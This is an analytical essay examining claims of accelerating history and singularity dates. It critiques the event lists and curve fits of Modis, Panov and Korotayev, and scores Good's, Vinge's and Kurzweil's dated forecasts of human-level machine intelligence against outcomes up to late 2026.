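The following illustration uses 28 invented dates, the same number as Modis had, spread evenly on a logarithmic scale from 15 billion years ago to 5 years ago. It assumes only that the compiler lists as many events from 10 to 100 years ago as from 10,000 to 100,000 years ago, regardless of what happened in history.

1. The oldest event is 3 billion times as far away as the newest. The natural logarithm of 3 billion is 21.8.
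2. Between 28 events there are 27 steps, so each step is 21.8/27, or 0.81. Each event is therefore 2.24 times closer to the present than the one before.
3. The wait for the next event is 1 − 1/2.24, or 0.55, of the time before the present. Taking logarithms, log(wait) = log(time before present) + log 0.55, which is a straight line with a slope of 1.
4. Modis measured the complexity that a milestone adds as one divided by the wait. In this list, its natural logarithm rises by 0.81 per milestone. The exponential that Modis fitted to his real milestones in 2002 rises by 0.755.

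The match does not depend on ending the calculation 5 years ago, since the similar calculation for Modis's bins ended 50 years ago and came even closer to his fit. The number of events matters more. Between 15 billion and 5 years ago, 20 events would give a rate of 1.15, while 40 would give 0.56.

The next table gives the last eight events on this list and the last eight on a list that a compiler with the same habit would have made in 1900.

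| Years before the list was made | Years to the next event | Date on a list from 2000 | Date on a list from 1900 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,432 | 794 | 568 | 468 |
| 638 | 354 | 1362 | 1262 |
| 284 | 158 | 1716 | 1616 |
| 127 | 70 | 1873 | 1773 |
| 56 | 31 | 1944 | 1844 |
| 25 | 14 | 1975 | 1875 |
| 11 | 6 | 1989 | 1889 |
| 5 | – | 1995 | 1895 |

Both lists give the same straight line and the same rate. If the waits between events keep shrinking in the same ratio, the waits after the last event add up to exactly five years, so the singularity falls in 2000 on one list and in 1900 on the other. Someone compiling a list in 1900 would not have known that the universe was billions of years old. Starting the list 100 million years ago, then a common estimate of the Earth's age, lowers the rate to 0.62 but leaves the slope at 1 and the singularity in 1900.

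At the same spacing, Drum's extension required seven more paradigm shifts between thirty years and about a month before he wrote. Modis's list has one for those decades, the Internet.

A blogger had derived the slope of 1 in much the same way in *Special Present fallacy explains accelerating paradigms shifts* (2006). The derivation assumes that a list-maker wants to cover a very long period and to include recent events so that readers can connect the list to their own lives. A list that does both will almost inevitably be crowded near the present. Twenty-eight events spaced evenly in years since the Big Bang would be 556 million years apart, and everything from the first fish to the Internet would fall within the last interval.

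The blogger also plotted Modis's waits against time before the present on ordinary axes and got an R² of 0.7. This is weak support, because on these axes a few waits of hundreds of millions of years or more determine the result, and the last ten thousand years have almost no effect on it.

The illustration does not rule out that history has sped up. Human technology surely changes faster than animal bodies evolve, and a fair list of important changes would probably be somewhat crowded toward the present. But the compiler's bias toward recent events can produce the whole line by itself, so the line is not evidence of how much history has sped up.

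### How the past gets shorter

As an example of how crowding comes about, the blogger said that someone in 1600 would have listed as many momentous events for the previous century as a modern compiler lists for the twentieth. The modern compiler reduces the sixteenth century to "the Reformation" but gives separate entries to radio, television, powered flight, nuclear weapons and the Internet.

In *New Millennium AI and the Convergence of History* (2006), the computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber presented his own list of events that seemed to converge on 2040. Counting back from that year in lifetimes of 80 years, he found that the main chapters of human history match intervals that halve each time. Modern humans began to leave Africa 512 lifetimes before 2040, agriculture began 128 lifetimes before it, and writing 64. He allowed each date an error of not much more than 10 percent.

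He then gave reasons to doubt the pattern. He was born in 1963, did not expect to live long past 2040 and wanted to see the convergence, so he might have picked the events that suited him. He also pointed out that the historians Kurzweil relied on were all contemporaries. He suggested that a historian in 1525 could have started with Western printing around 1444, added Columbus's voyage 48 years later and the Reformation about 24 years after that, and predicted that history would converge around 1540. To explain the pattern, he proposed that people and societies give equal amounts of memory to past periods, each twice as long as the more recent one after it.

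Modis also conceded, in his 2012 chapter, that people remember fewer important events the further back they look, and that this "by itself would suffice" to explain the exponential pattern of his milestones. In 2025 he argued that his results still hold, because the most important milestones are likely to be remembered even over 700,000 years, and because his forecasts depend mainly on the six milestones since the Renaissance, a period too short for anyone to have forgotten a major one.

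His reply covers events that people forget, but not separate events that they later merge into one. In his own 2025 data, a single milestone dated 104 years before 2000 combines 19 entries, including modern physics and the First World War. A compiler in 1920 would hardly have treated the war and the new physics as one event. Five centuries are long enough for merging to matter, since the historian of 1525 had found his acceleration within a single century.

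### The Weber–Fechner objection and Korotayev's reply

Korotayev links the bias to the Weber–Fechner law of perception. The physiologist Ernst Weber's part of the law holds that the smallest change a person can notice is a constant proportion of the original. In an example from the Psychonomic Society's *Keeping track of time*, someone who needs an extra 5 grams to notice a difference from a 100-gram weight will need an extra 50 grams with a one-kilogram weight. Gustav Fechner's law adds that the strength of a sensation grows with the logarithm of the stimulus.

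If the same holds for time, events 10 and 20 years ago feel as far apart as events 1,000 and 2,000 years ago, and a compiler who spaces entries by feel will space them evenly on a logarithmic scale, as in the invented list. Kreinovich, at the University of Texas at El Paso, reports that a logarithm describes people's sense of elapsed time better than a power law does. But nobody has a sense of how long ago the Cambrian explosion was, so for most of the chart the law is only an analogy. Recency bias can arise without it, because fuller records of recent events and the merging of older ones would also crowd a list toward the present.

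In *How Singular Is the Twenty-First-Century Singularity?*, a chapter in a volume on the singularity, Korotayev (2020) accepts that the Weber–Fechner effect can produce a hyperbolic series. But he attributes the pattern in Modis's and Kurzweil's data, and in a separate list by the Russian physicist Alexander Panov, "first of all" to a real hyperbolic acceleration. In *Fresh Look at the Global History*, a review of the volume, Harper (2020) judged that the chapter clearly shows the pattern to be real.

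One way to defend this position is to find a measure of acceleration that doesn't depend on anyone's choice of events. Korotayev (2020) compares the pace of events in Panov's list with Kremer's estimates of world population in *О взаимосвязи между формулой увеличения планетарной сложности и уравнением гиперболического роста численности*, a Russian article on complexity and population. The correlation is 0.997, stronger than Korotayev had expected. He explains it by Kremer's theory that more people produce more inventions.

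The invented list matches population almost as well. Its pace at nine dates between about 14,000 BCE and 1975 has a correlation of 0.99 with Kremer's population figures for those dates. Any two series that stay nearly flat for millennia and then rise sharply in the twentieth century will correlate closely, even if neither influences the other. The comparison also cannot cover the deep past, and half the events in the invented list come before *Homo sapiens*.

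Population growth still gives Korotayev's side some support, because it was much faster after 1700 than before and does not depend on which events list-makers remember. Some real acceleration in recent centuries is therefore likely, but the correlation does not measure how much of the crowding in the lists that acceleration explains.

### Tests that could separate the two

Comparing lists made in different centuries would test directly for recency bias. In the table above, the compiler of 1900 lists six events between 1600 and 1900, while the compiler of 2000 lists two. If the crowding came only from real acceleration, both would list about the same number. A researcher could count entries for the same period in old and new editions of one encyclopedia, which would keep editorial habits roughly constant. A fall from six to two would suggest that recency bias explains all of the crowding,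 and a smaller fall would give an estimate of how much it explains.

Later historians may also drop events for good reason, because they know which ones turned out not to matter. This doesn't make the chart sound, because if hindsight shortens the list of late nineteenth-century events, it will probably shorten the late twentieth-century list too, and a forecaster doesn't yet have that hindsight.

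A related test is whether the date on which a list converges depends on when the list was compiled. Recency bias would move the date forward a year for each year the compiler waits, while a real hyperbola would keep it fixed. Henry Adams's date of 1921 is the closest thing to an early data point, but he derived it from a rule, not from a list of events.

The other approach is to choose events by a fixed rule that ignores when they happened. In his replies to both Drum and Kelly, Kurzweil pointed to a chart that comes closer to this than the countdown does. It plots how long communication technologies took to come into mass use. By his figures, the telephone took about half a century to reach a quarter of the US population, and the Web took about seven years.

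Adoption times are better evidence of acceleration than a list of milestones, because Kurzweil uses the same threshold for every technology and plots the results against ordinary time. But he chose which inventions to include, they span little more than a century, and the Web spread quickly partly because people already had telephone lines and personal computers. If the telephone dates from 1876 and the Web from 1991, adoption times halved about every forty years. That trend is exponential, so it gives no date for a singularity.

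## Panov, Korotayev and the fits that point to the 2020s

Two Russian researchers used lists of events to estimate when the trend would end, which Kurzweil's chart cannot show. Alexander Panov, a physicist at Moscow State University, used his own list, and Andrey Korotayev later fitted curves to both Panov's list and Modis's.

### Panov's list and the year 2004

Panov's *Scaling law of the biological evolution* (2005) lists 19 "biospheric revolutions", from the origin of life 4 billion years ago to the "information revolution" of 1950. Others include the Cambrian explosion, the end of the dinosaurs, the first stone tools and the first states. The Russian version adds a twentieth, the collapse of the communist bloc in 1991.

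Suppose each phase is shorter than the one before by a constant factor α. Event number n then falls at

tₙ = t* − T/αⁿ,

where T is the length of the whole series and t* is the date on which it converges. Taking logarithms gives log(t* − tₙ) = log T − n log α, so the logarithm of the time remaining falls in a straight line as the event number rises. Panov fitted all three constants and found that α was 2.67, give or take 0.15, and that t* was 2004, give or take 15 years.

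The 1950 event came 54 years before the end date of 2004. Dividing 54 repeatedly by 2.67 puts the next revolutions in 1984, 1996 and 2001, with infinitely many more before 2004. Panov did not expect this to happen. He concluded that humanity lives near the end of a four-billion-year cycle, and warned that his formula only describes the data and cannot support serious long-range prediction.

Panov extended the series one step back, to the chemical evolution that preceded life. The formula implies that this phase lasted 5 to 7 billion years, longer than the Earth has existed, while the evidence he cites puts it below 0.2 billion. He hypothesized that the chemistry took place on planets around older stars and that life then travelled to Earth. A simpler conclusion is that the formula failed its one test outside the original list of events.

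Panov wrote that no exact method exists for selecting the revolutions on his list and that each date could move by up to 30 percent. For human history he used the periods of the historian Igor Diakonov and the physicist Sergei Kapitza, who had both already concluded that history accelerates. Kapitza had proposed a factor of 2.5 to 3, so Panov's 2.67 partly repeats the acceleration already built into the periods he used.

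### How Korotayev found 2029 and 2027

Korotayev (2018), in *The 21st Century Singularity and its Big History Implications*, admits to serious doubts about both lists, including the choice of events and their dates. He changed his mind after fitting the same kind of curve to each. The procedure has four steps:

1. Invert the gap between each event and the next to get a rate of events per year.
2. Choose a trial end date and calculate how many years remained before it at each event.
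3. Plot the rate against the years remaining on a log-log plot, and fit a straight line.
4. Try other end dates and keep the one with the closest fit.

For the Modis–Kurzweil list, which is Modis's milestones without the Big Bang, the best-fitting end date was 2029, with an exponent of 1.003 and an R² of 0.9989. For Panov's list it was 2027, with an exponent of 1.01 and an R² of 0.9991. With the exponents rounded to 1, the rates are 2.054/(2029 − t) and 1.886/(2027 − t). Panov's method and Korotayev's thus give end dates 23 years apart for nearly the same series.

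Korotayev was impressed that the lists agreed, because Modis and Panov had worked unaware of each other and had no sources in common. Between 400 million and 150,000 years ago, Modis has ten events and Panov seven, and few of the individual events match. This is good evidence against copying, but it does not rule out a bias that both compilers may share, such as one toward recent events.

### What an R² of 0.999 is worth

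R² compares a curve's errors with the total spread of the data. The gaps here range from billions of years to about forty years, so even a large error barely lowers R². With the best-fitting end dates, the curves are still off by about a fifth on a typical gap.

The two axes also come from the same dates. If one event falls x years before the singularity and the next falls x′ years before it, the gap between them is x − x′. Unless the events come in tight clusters, this gap is a sizeable fraction of x, so the logarithms of the two must rise and fall together. If each new event left a random 20 to 80 percent of the remaining time, about 24 events would cover the span of Panov's list, and the log-log fit would typically have a slope near 1 and an R² of about 0.995. The real lists are more regular than that, but Modis had sorted his dates into logarithmic bins, and Panov had taken periods from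 writers who already believed that periods were getting shorter.

Korotayev (2024) found the same problem in a more extreme form in *Complexity growth patterns in the Big History*. He applied the method to the epochs after the Big Bang, when change slowed down, and got an R² of 0.999996. He dated each epoch by its midpoint and used its length as the gap. When an epoch ends many times later than it starts, its midpoint is about half its length, so the rate is always close to 0.5 divided by the time elapsed. The fitted constant was 0.549. Korotayev concedes that the definition produces the curve "independent of the data". When he plotted ten events by their number in the sequence instead, R² fell to 0.97. The 2018 fits define the rate in the same way, but the effect is milder because their successive events are closer together.

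The errors are not independent either, because each date ends one gap and begins the next. A mistake in one date therefore shortens one gap and lengthens the other. Panov dates the appearance of standardised stone tools to 400,000 years ago, which makes the gap before it 250,000 years and the gap after it 275,000. Moving that date back by the 30 percent he allows shortens the first gap to 130,000 years and lengthens the second to 395,000.

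### Other end dates

The next table repeats the fit for other end dates, using Korotayev's published dates, or the midpoint where he gives a range.

| End date | Modis–Kurzweil exponent | Modis–Kurzweil R² | Panov exponent | Panov R² |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2000 | 0.99 | 0.9986 | 1.00 | 0.9988 |
| 2027 | 1.00 | 0.9989 | 1.01 | 0.9990 |
| 2045 | 1.01 | 0.9989 | 1.02 | 0.9990 |
| 2060 | 1.01 | 0.9988 | 1.02 | 0.9989 |
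| 2100 | 1.02 | 0.9984 | 1.03 | 0.9985 |

The optimum is real but very flat. Moving the end date from 2027 to 2045 changes R² by less than 0.0001, and moving it to 2100 lowers R² by only 0.0005. If the errors were independent, a standard 95 percent range for the end date would run from roughly 2000 to 2075 for either list. Every date in the table gives an exponent near 1, so the exponent doesn't help in choosing a date.

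Within that range, the last few events largely decide the date. Most of Panov's list fixes the constant at about 1.9, so the time remaining until the end date at any event is about 1.9 times the gap to the next event. The last gap, from 1950 to 1991, is 41 years, and 1950 plus 1.9 × 41 is 2028. If the list had ended with the first mass-market personal computers in 1977 instead of the collapse of the communist bloc, the last gap would be 27 years. Repeating the whole fit with that one change moves the best end date to about 2002.

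The match between the dates 2027 and 2029 and the 1960 population equation, which reached infinity in late 2026, is weak evidence for the same reason. Korotayev considers the matching dates largely a coincidence, but he argues that the equations' shared form reflects a real link. He cites calculations by Alexey Fomin, who found that world population grew by a factor of 2.5 to 2.8 between revolutions, about the same factor by which the gaps shrank. However, a population on a hyperbola that reaches infinity in the 2020s grows by a factor of 2.67 whenever the time remaining shrinks by the same factor. Panov's events are spaced that way, so Fomin's result mostly restates the two fits.

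Bellina and colleagues offer an explanation that does not depend on population. In their model, each new development can combine with any set of earlier ones, so the rate of events grows exponentially with the number that have already happened. This produces Korotayev's hyperbola. But they assumed that any combination might matter because they knew of no specific mechanism, and they warn that the fitted constants are unsuitable for long-term prediction.

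### An inflection instead of an explosion

Korotayev does not expect the explosion that his equation implies if taken literally. He reads the end date as a sign that acceleration is about to give way to a long slowdown. His main argument is an analogy with population, whose growth began to slow decades before the date at which its equation goes to infinity. He believes that the pace of change in general also began to slow decades before 2027 and 2029, and cites Huebner's and Modis's work among the evidence.

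This reading is almost certainly right that change must fall below the hyperbola before the end date, since no real rate becomes infinite. But change need not slow down in absolute terms. The pace could keep rising exponentially or hold steady, and the fit cannot show whether it will slow, because a hyperbola has no inflection point. The lists also show no slowdown beginning in the 1970s, since the last gaps on both run into the 1990s and lie close to the curve.

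Similar calculations gave other dates. Korotayev reports that Sergey Grinchenko found a singularity in 1981 and, like Korotayev, interpreted the years since as a slowdown. Any end date can be interpreted as the start of a slowdown, so this interpretation gives no reason to prefer 2027 to 1981.

### A singularity in 2018 and another in 2106

Leonid Grinin, Anton Grinin and Korotayev applied the method to technology alone in a 2020 paper. In an expanded version, *The Cybernetic Revolution and Singularity* (2022), they obtained 2018 as the end date of a fitted hyperbola. People sometimes summarise the result as a peak in technological growth around 2018, but the researchers did not measure a peak.

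Their data come from a theory that divides the past 40,000 years into four eras: hunting and gathering, farming and crafts, industry, and a "scientific-cybernetic" era that began in 1955. Each era has six phases, from the first appearance of a new way of producing things to its dominance and the preparation of the next. The first three eras last 30,000, 9,400 and 525 years, and the first phase takes up 29 to 33 percent of each. The authors consider these proportions too stable to be accidental. But they chose the boundaries themselves, and say in a footnote that many of the dates are "rounded up or down for the calculation's goal".

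A fit to the 19 completed phases gave an end date of 2018, with an exponent of 0.9 and an R² of 0.98. The authors then added four phases that they expect to last 35, 25, 15 and 10 years, the first of which began in 1995. This moved the end date to 2106 and left R² at 0.98. The expected phases shrink in much the same proportions as earlier ones, so any curve through them would have to converge after 2080. The 2106 date therefore follows from the forecast and provides no evidence for it.

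In their own chronology, the acceleration stops long before 2018. The last phase of the industrial era lasted 26 years, from 1929 to 1955, and the next lasted 40. The fitted curve gives about 27 years for that second phase and about 11 for the one after it, which began in 1995 and, by their dating, is still going on after 31 years.

They attribute the swings to the phases and, in this century, to an ageing population. They expect older people's demand for new medicine to speed up technology from the 2030s. Later, they expect technology to slow again because societies with many old people will want fewer new things. In the Technology Networks interview *Have Technological Advances Peaked?*, Korotayev put the second singularity at 2106, give or take 20 to 30 years. He said that the first had already occurred and that "we now live in a decelerating world". He saw no reason to expect the acceleration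 of the 2030s to exceed that of the 1950s and 1960s. In artificial intelligence, he said, experts expected breakthroughs in only two or three of twelve fields.

### How the dates stand in late 2026

Panov's range for the singularity ended in 2019. The 2027 date is weeks away, and the explosion its formula implies has not come. Starting from 1991, the formula for Panov's list requires new revolutions in 2010, 2019, 2023 and 2025, and then four more by early December 2026. No compiler would find four events in one year that rank with farming or the first states. The curve for the Modis–Kurzweil list requires events in about 2012, 2020, 2024 and 2026. Some of those dates could be matched to advances in AI, but Modis has added only one milestone after the Internet, the arrival of AI in 2023. Adding it to the fit moves the best end date from about 2029 to about 2050. Newer data have also moved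 the singularity later in the population and output curves.

This counts against the explosion, which Korotayev never predicted, but it is little help in judging his predicted slowdown. World output has grown more slowly since the 1960s, which gives his view some support, but the growth rate has not kept falling. AI is harder to reconcile with a slowdown, because AI systems have recently solved famous open problems in mathematics and write most of the code at the leading laboratories. The authors could reply that their third phase, due around 2030, has begun a little early, although they expected it to start in medicine. The forecast about twelve fields cannot be scored, because the interview does not name them.

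Several observations by 2036 would count against one of these forecasts. If 2029 passes without a burst of new milestones, the literal hyperbola will have failed, and refitting it with a later date should not change that verdict. Sustained growth in world output above the 5 percent rate of the 1960s would contradict Korotayev's limit on the coming acceleration, as would several new events that people unaware of these forecasts ranked with the Internet.

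A decade without any acceleration would weaken Grinin and colleagues' scheme, though they allow for the upturn to begin as late as the early 2040s. If it has not begun by then, their date of 2106 fails too, because it depends on phases that will not have happened.

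## Vinge's and Kurzweil's dated forecasts of machine intelligence

Panov and Korotayev calculated end dates but named no event to look for. Other forecasters have given dates for a specific event, the creation of a machine at least as intelligent as a person. Many of them trace the idea to John von Neumann's remark about an approaching "essential singularity".

Ulam (1958) reported the remark in a single sentence of *John von Neumann 1903-1957*, an obituary of his friend. The sentence described an "essential singularity" "beyond which human affairs, as we know them, could not continue", but did not mention a date or thinking machines. In mathematics, an essential singularity is a point near which a function takes almost every possible value, so the term fits a loss of predictability better than a curve that goes to infinity. According to Ulam, von Neumann forecast the approach and course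 of the Second World War with amazing accuracy, but wrongly expected another calamity almost immediately afterwards.

### Good's moving date

In 1965 the British mathematician I. J. Good described an ultraintelligent machine, one far better than anyone at every intellectual activity, and thought it "more probable than not" that people would build one before the end of the twentieth century. Muehlhauser (2016), who tracked down the original sources of early AI forecasts for Open Philanthropy, found that Good had given more exact dates in other years.

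| Year of forecast | Expected date | Years ahead |
|---|---|---|
| 1959 | about 1979 (range 1972 to 1989) | 20 |
| 1962 | 1978 | 16 |
| 1970 | about 1994 (give or take 10 years) | 24 |

Over the eleven years from 1959 to 1970, the expected date moved fifteen years later. The last range ran out in 2004.

Good's contemporaries were more divided than accounts of early AI hype suggest. In a 1972 survey of 67 British and American computer scientists, 27 percent expected machines with adult human intelligence within 20 years, while 42 percent correctly expected them to take more than 50.

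### Vinge's window

Vernor Vinge, a mathematician at San Diego State University and science fiction writer, made the next generation's best-known forecast at a NASA symposium. In *The Coming Technological Singularity*, Vinge (1993) expected people to have the means to create superhuman intelligence within thirty years. The writer Charles Platt had pointed out that AI enthusiasts had been making such claims for thirty years, so Vinge added fixed dates. He wrote that he would be surprised if it happened before 2005 or after 2030.

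Vinge listed four ways it could happen: intelligent computers, computer networks that "wake up", very close links between people and computers, and biological improvement of the brain. Any of the four would fulfil the forecast, so it is easier to satisfy than a forecast about AI alone.

Vinge based his dates largely on the steady improvement of computer hardware. At a 1992 workshop he cited, some participants thought the largest computers were within a factor of a thousand of the human brain's power, while others suspected the gap was a factor of up to ten billion. If computing power doubles every 18 months, a thousandfold gap closes in 15 years, in 2007, and a ten-billionfold gap in 50 years, in 2042. Only the earlier date falls within Vinge's window.

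Unusually, he also described what would happen if his forecast failed. Hardware would stop improving in the early 2000s because engineers could not automate the design of increasingly complex machines, and nothing would ever "wake up". In slides for a later talk, Vinge (2005) considered a failure of software instead, in which software's effectiveness grows only with the logarithm of hardware's effectiveness. Each doubling of hardware would then improve software by the same amount, so exponential growth in hardware would produce only linear progress in software. He called the singularity "not at all a sure thing".

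Computation has kept getting cheaper, and AI now outperforms people at some intellectual work, so neither kind of failure has occurred. But Vinge expected superhuman intelligence to set off change faster than any earlier technical revolution, and the world economy is still growing at about 3 percent a year. If nothing like that happens by the end of 2030, four years from now, his forecast will have failed by his own criteria.

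### How Kurzweil reached 2029 and 2045

Ray Kurzweil turned the hardware trend into a forecasting method. His "law of accelerating returns" holds that measures of information technology, above all the computation a dollar buys, grow exponentially even through wars and recessions. Kurzweil explained in *How My Predictions Are Faring* (2010) that engineers use each generation of tools to build the next. Any one technology follows an S-curve, but when it nears its limits, the pressure for further progress brings in a successor. He counts five technologies in computing so far (electromechanical calculators, relays, vacuum tubes, transistors and integrated circuits), so the belief that a successor always arrives in time rests on four transitions.

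The forecast dates follow in five steps:

1. Plot the calculations per second that $1,000 buys, and extend the curve. In Scientific American, Kurzweil put the doubling time at three years from 1910 to 1950, two years until 1966 and one year when he was writing. He called growth with a shrinking doubling time "double exponential".
2. Estimate how much the brain computes. An essay reprinted in Kurzweil (2020), *15 year anniversary of the book the Singularity Is Near*, gives 2 × 10¹⁶ calculations a second, or 200 a second for each of a hundred trillion connections between neurons. In 2005 he used 10¹⁶.
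3. Find the year in which $1,000 buys that much. The Kurzweil Library's *Long Live AI* (2005) quotes him as expecting it by around 2020.
4. Allow time for software, which he expected to come from scanning the brain and copying the methods of each region. This leads to a machine that can pass for human by 2029.
5. Continue the curve until the computing hardware produced in one year has a billion times the capacity of all human brains. *The Law of Accelerating Returns Revisited*, the appendix to his 2005 book, takes ten billion brains at 10¹⁶ each, or 10²⁶ in total. By the mid-2040s, $1,000 was to buy 10²⁶ calculations a second, so a trillion dollars would buy 10³⁵, a billion times the human total. This is the basis for 2045.

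*Halfway to the Singularity* (2025) notes that Kurzweil never explained why the threshold is a billion. The choice hardly matters on his assumptions. AI Impacts' *Kurzweil, The Singularity is Near* reconstructs his argument from a starting point of 10¹⁷ calculations per second per $1,000 in the early 2030s. Reaching 10²⁶ by the mid-2040s requires a doubling about every five months, so a threshold of a million would bring the date forward by only about four years. If computing power doubled every 18 months instead, the same change would move the date by 15 years.

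### The hardware trend since 2005

Kurzweil's later figures fall short of his forecast that $1,000 would buy 10¹⁶ calculations a second by 2020. In 2024 he told Science Friday that a dollar had most recently bought 135 billion calculations a second, or 1.35 × 10¹⁴ for $1,000, which is about 1/74 of that. Next Big Idea Club's *What Merging with AI Could Mean for Humanity* gives a later figure from him of half a trillion per dollar, still 1/20 of the forecast.

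In 2005 a dollar bought about 12 million calculations a second, according to Honigmann's *Spectator* review of Kurzweil's latest book. Between then and Kurzweil's recent figures, that amount doubled about every 15 or 16 months, but his forecast for 2020 required it to double every nine months. In the Computer History Museum's *Ray Kurzweil Interview* (2009), he predicted another billionfold gain in 25 years, which requires a doubling every ten months.

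Kurzweil's figures for 1939 and today give an average doubling time of about 18 months. He told Science Friday that the record was "an absolutely straight line on a logarithmic graph". That describes exponential growth, but his 2045 date for the singularity depends on double exponential growth. If the computing power that $1,000 buys continues to double every 18 months, it will match a human brain around 2030 and reach 10²⁶ calculations a second around 2080. In 2045 it will be about 10¹⁹, ten million times less than his argument requires.

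The shortfall matters much less for the 2029 forecast. Being 74 times behind means that brain-scale computation cost about $74,000 in 2023 instead of $1,000, which is no obstacle to a large company. Kurzweil has also lowered his estimate of the computation needed for human ability, while keeping the date at 2029. On Science Friday he put it at "about a trillion" calculations a second, 10,000 times less than before, and at his own prices that much computation cost under $8.

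Armstrong and Sotala (2012), in *How We're Predicting AI*, make a more basic objection to arguments from hardware. They distinguish "grind", work that can be done with enough money and effort, from "insight", and argue that forecasters can predict AI's arrival from a hardware trend only if they first show that no new insight is needed. Kurzweil addressed this with his plan to copy the brain, but engineers instead built today's leading AI systems by training large neural networks on text and other data.

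Kurzweil also applied the law to progress in general, saying that its pace doubles every decade. Measured in years of progress at the pace of 2000, the century's ten decades would then be worth 20, 40, 80 and so on up to 10,240 years, for a total of about 20,000, the number he gave. In his more recent version, the next ten years will bring 175 years of progress at today's rate. That implies a doubling time of about 1.6 years, close to that of computing power per dollar, so he seems to have replaced progress in general with progress in computing. Productivity figures show no sign of either rate. *Halfway to the Singularity* reports that American productivity grew by 36 percent from 1990 to 2004 and by 18 percent from 2005 to 2019.

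### Scoring the lists for 2009 and 2019

In *The Age of Spiritual Machines* (1999), Kurzweil listed predictions for 2009, 2019 and later years. He scored the 2009 list twice in 2010. Early in the year he counted 108 predictions and judged 102 of them entirely or essentially correct, according to the science journalist John Rennie in IEEE Spectrum's *Ray Kurzweil's Slippery Futurism* (2010). By October he had divided the same material into 147 predictions, with 115 entirely correct, 12 essentially correct, 17 partly correct and 3 wrong. The 86 percent he has quoted since combines the entirely and essentially correct predictions.

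Stuart Armstrong divided the list into 172 statements for *Assessing Kurzweil* and asked volunteers to rate each one as true, weakly true, cannot decide, weakly false or false. Nine people volunteered directly and others through Youtopia, a volunteering site. In 2020 he repeated the exercise on 105 statements about 2019, and *Halfway to the Singularity* gives the totals. The volunteers' rows in the table show shares of individual ratings, counting weakly true as true and weakly false as false.

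| Scorer | List | Statements | Right | Partly right or undecided | Wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kurzweil, early 2010 | 2009 | 108 | 94% | 3% | 3% |
| Kurzweil, October 2010 | 2009 | 147 | 86% | 12% | 2% |
| Armstrong's volunteers | 2009 | 172 | 42% | 12% | 46% |
| Youtopia volunteers | 2009 | 172 | 30% | 13% | 57% |
| Armstrong's volunteers, 2020 | 2019 | 105 | 24% | 9% | 67% |

Much of the gap comes from how generously each scorer read the predictions. Kurzweil predicted that personal computers would be "commonly embedded in clothing and jewelry", and he counted this as true because people wore music players and carried phones in their pockets. He marked "three-dimensional chips are commonly used" as correct, while citing analysts who expected one of the main kinds to reach 6 percent of the chip market by 2015. He called predictions that were a few years from coming true essentially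 correct because the book made its forecasts by decade, not by year. Yet he told Fortune (2017) that 78 percent had been right "exactly to the year".

How the text is divided into statements also affects the score. Armstrong's list separates the prediction that intelligent roads would be in use, mainly for long-distance travel, from the prediction that local roads would still be mostly conventional. One volunteer marked the first false and the second true, so a failed forecast about driverless travel was scored as half right. When driverless cars did arrive, they came to local roads first. Fortune's *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans* reported that in November 2026 Waymo's cars were giving more than half a million rides a week on city streets, while the company had paused them on freeways.

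Rennie complained that Kurzweil's clearest successes were often unoriginal and that most of his other claims had so many loopholes that they were almost impossible to refute. In 1990 Kurzweil had predicted portable computers connected to international networks of libraries and information services. But the French government had been giving telephone subscribers free terminals for its Minitel network since 1981, and by 1987 people in France were using almost three million of them to look up phone numbers and chat with strangers. Kurzweil did make some precise predictions. For example, he said a computer would beat the world chess champion by 1998, and one did in 1997.

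Nobody knows what score an informed person would have got in 1999, so the percentages do not show how much skill Kurzweil had. Several of the predictions could also come true or fail together because they assume the same improvement in chips. Even so, 30 to 42 percent is respectable for specific claims made ten years ahead. In *The errors, insights and lessons of famous AI predictions*, Armstrong, Sotala and ÓhÉigeartaigh (2014) judged the predictions surprisingly good and Kurzweil's own assessment of them very inaccurate.

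*Halfway to the Singularity* reports that many of the failed predictions for 2009 had come true by 2020. This is an impression, since the volunteers did not rescore the 2009 predictions. A reader of *Assessing Kurzweil* gave live captions and translation apps as examples of late successes. The reader thought Kurzweil had overestimated changes in hardware and biology but done much better on software. This is surprising because his method starts from hardware.

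A ten-year forecast that came true ten years late could mean that Kurzweil's dates are always ten years early or that everything takes twice as long as he expects. His 1999 forecast for 2029 would move to 2039 in the first case and 2059 in the second. His 2019 list did worse than his 2009 list, as it would if his errors grew the further ahead he forecast.

### The 2029 forecast in late 2026

Kurzweil has stated the forecast in two forms. The first is that a computer will pass the Turing test by convincing judges in conversation that it is human. He has a $20,000 bet on this with the software pioneer Mitchell Kapor, under rules he published in 2002 that require long interviews with both the computer and human competitors. The second, quoted in *Machines of Loving Grace* (2025), is that AI will "do everything that any human being can do". This is much harder, because it includes physical work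 and requires AI to match the best person at each task.

AI has advanced fastest in the kind of work that Armstrong and Sotala thought hardest to forecast, solving problems that need insight. Their example was the Riemann hypothesis, a question about prime numbers that had been open since the nineteenth century, and they noted that mathematicians seldom try to predict when such problems will be solved. In November 2026 mathematicians had a proof, found with AI.

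Current forecasts of general AI ability differ by more than twenty years, partly because they use different definitions. On 25 November 2026, DeepMind co-founder Shane Legg gave a provisional 65 percent chance of "Minimal AGI", a system that can do the mental tasks people typically can, before 2028, according to Digg's *Shane Legg gives 'Minimal AGI' before 2028 a 65% shot*. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (June 2026) used a higher standard. It reports panel forecasts of when AI would beat professionals at the 90th percentile in every mainly non-physical occupation, assuming that this happens this century. The median expert said 2050, and the median superforecaster, someone with an excellent record in forecasting contests, said 2047.

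The institute polled its panels in April and May, before the autumn's results in mathematics, so their forecasts may already be outdated. Legg may be too optimistic because he helps run a company that is trying to build such a system. If he is right, the Turing test version of Kurzweil's forecast will probably come true on time. Machines look unlikely to do "everything that any human being can do" by 2029, since that is a harder standard than the one the panels expected them to meet around mid-century.

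Kurzweil wrongly told Science Friday that nobody else expected human-level AI within 30 years when he made his forecast. Vinge had predicted this in 1993, and Good had been giving shorter timelines since 1959. Kurzweil stands out for keeping the same date for more than 25 years, whereas Good repeatedly changed his.

### Do forecasters expect to live to see it?

The Maes–Garreau law is the suspicion that people predict wonderful technology will arrive just in time for them to benefit from it. Kevin Kelly coined the term in 2007, naming it after the MIT researcher Pattie Maes and the journalist Joel Garreau. Maes had listed colleagues who predicted that people would upload their minds into computers, and found that each colleague's predicted date fell close to their seventieth birthday.

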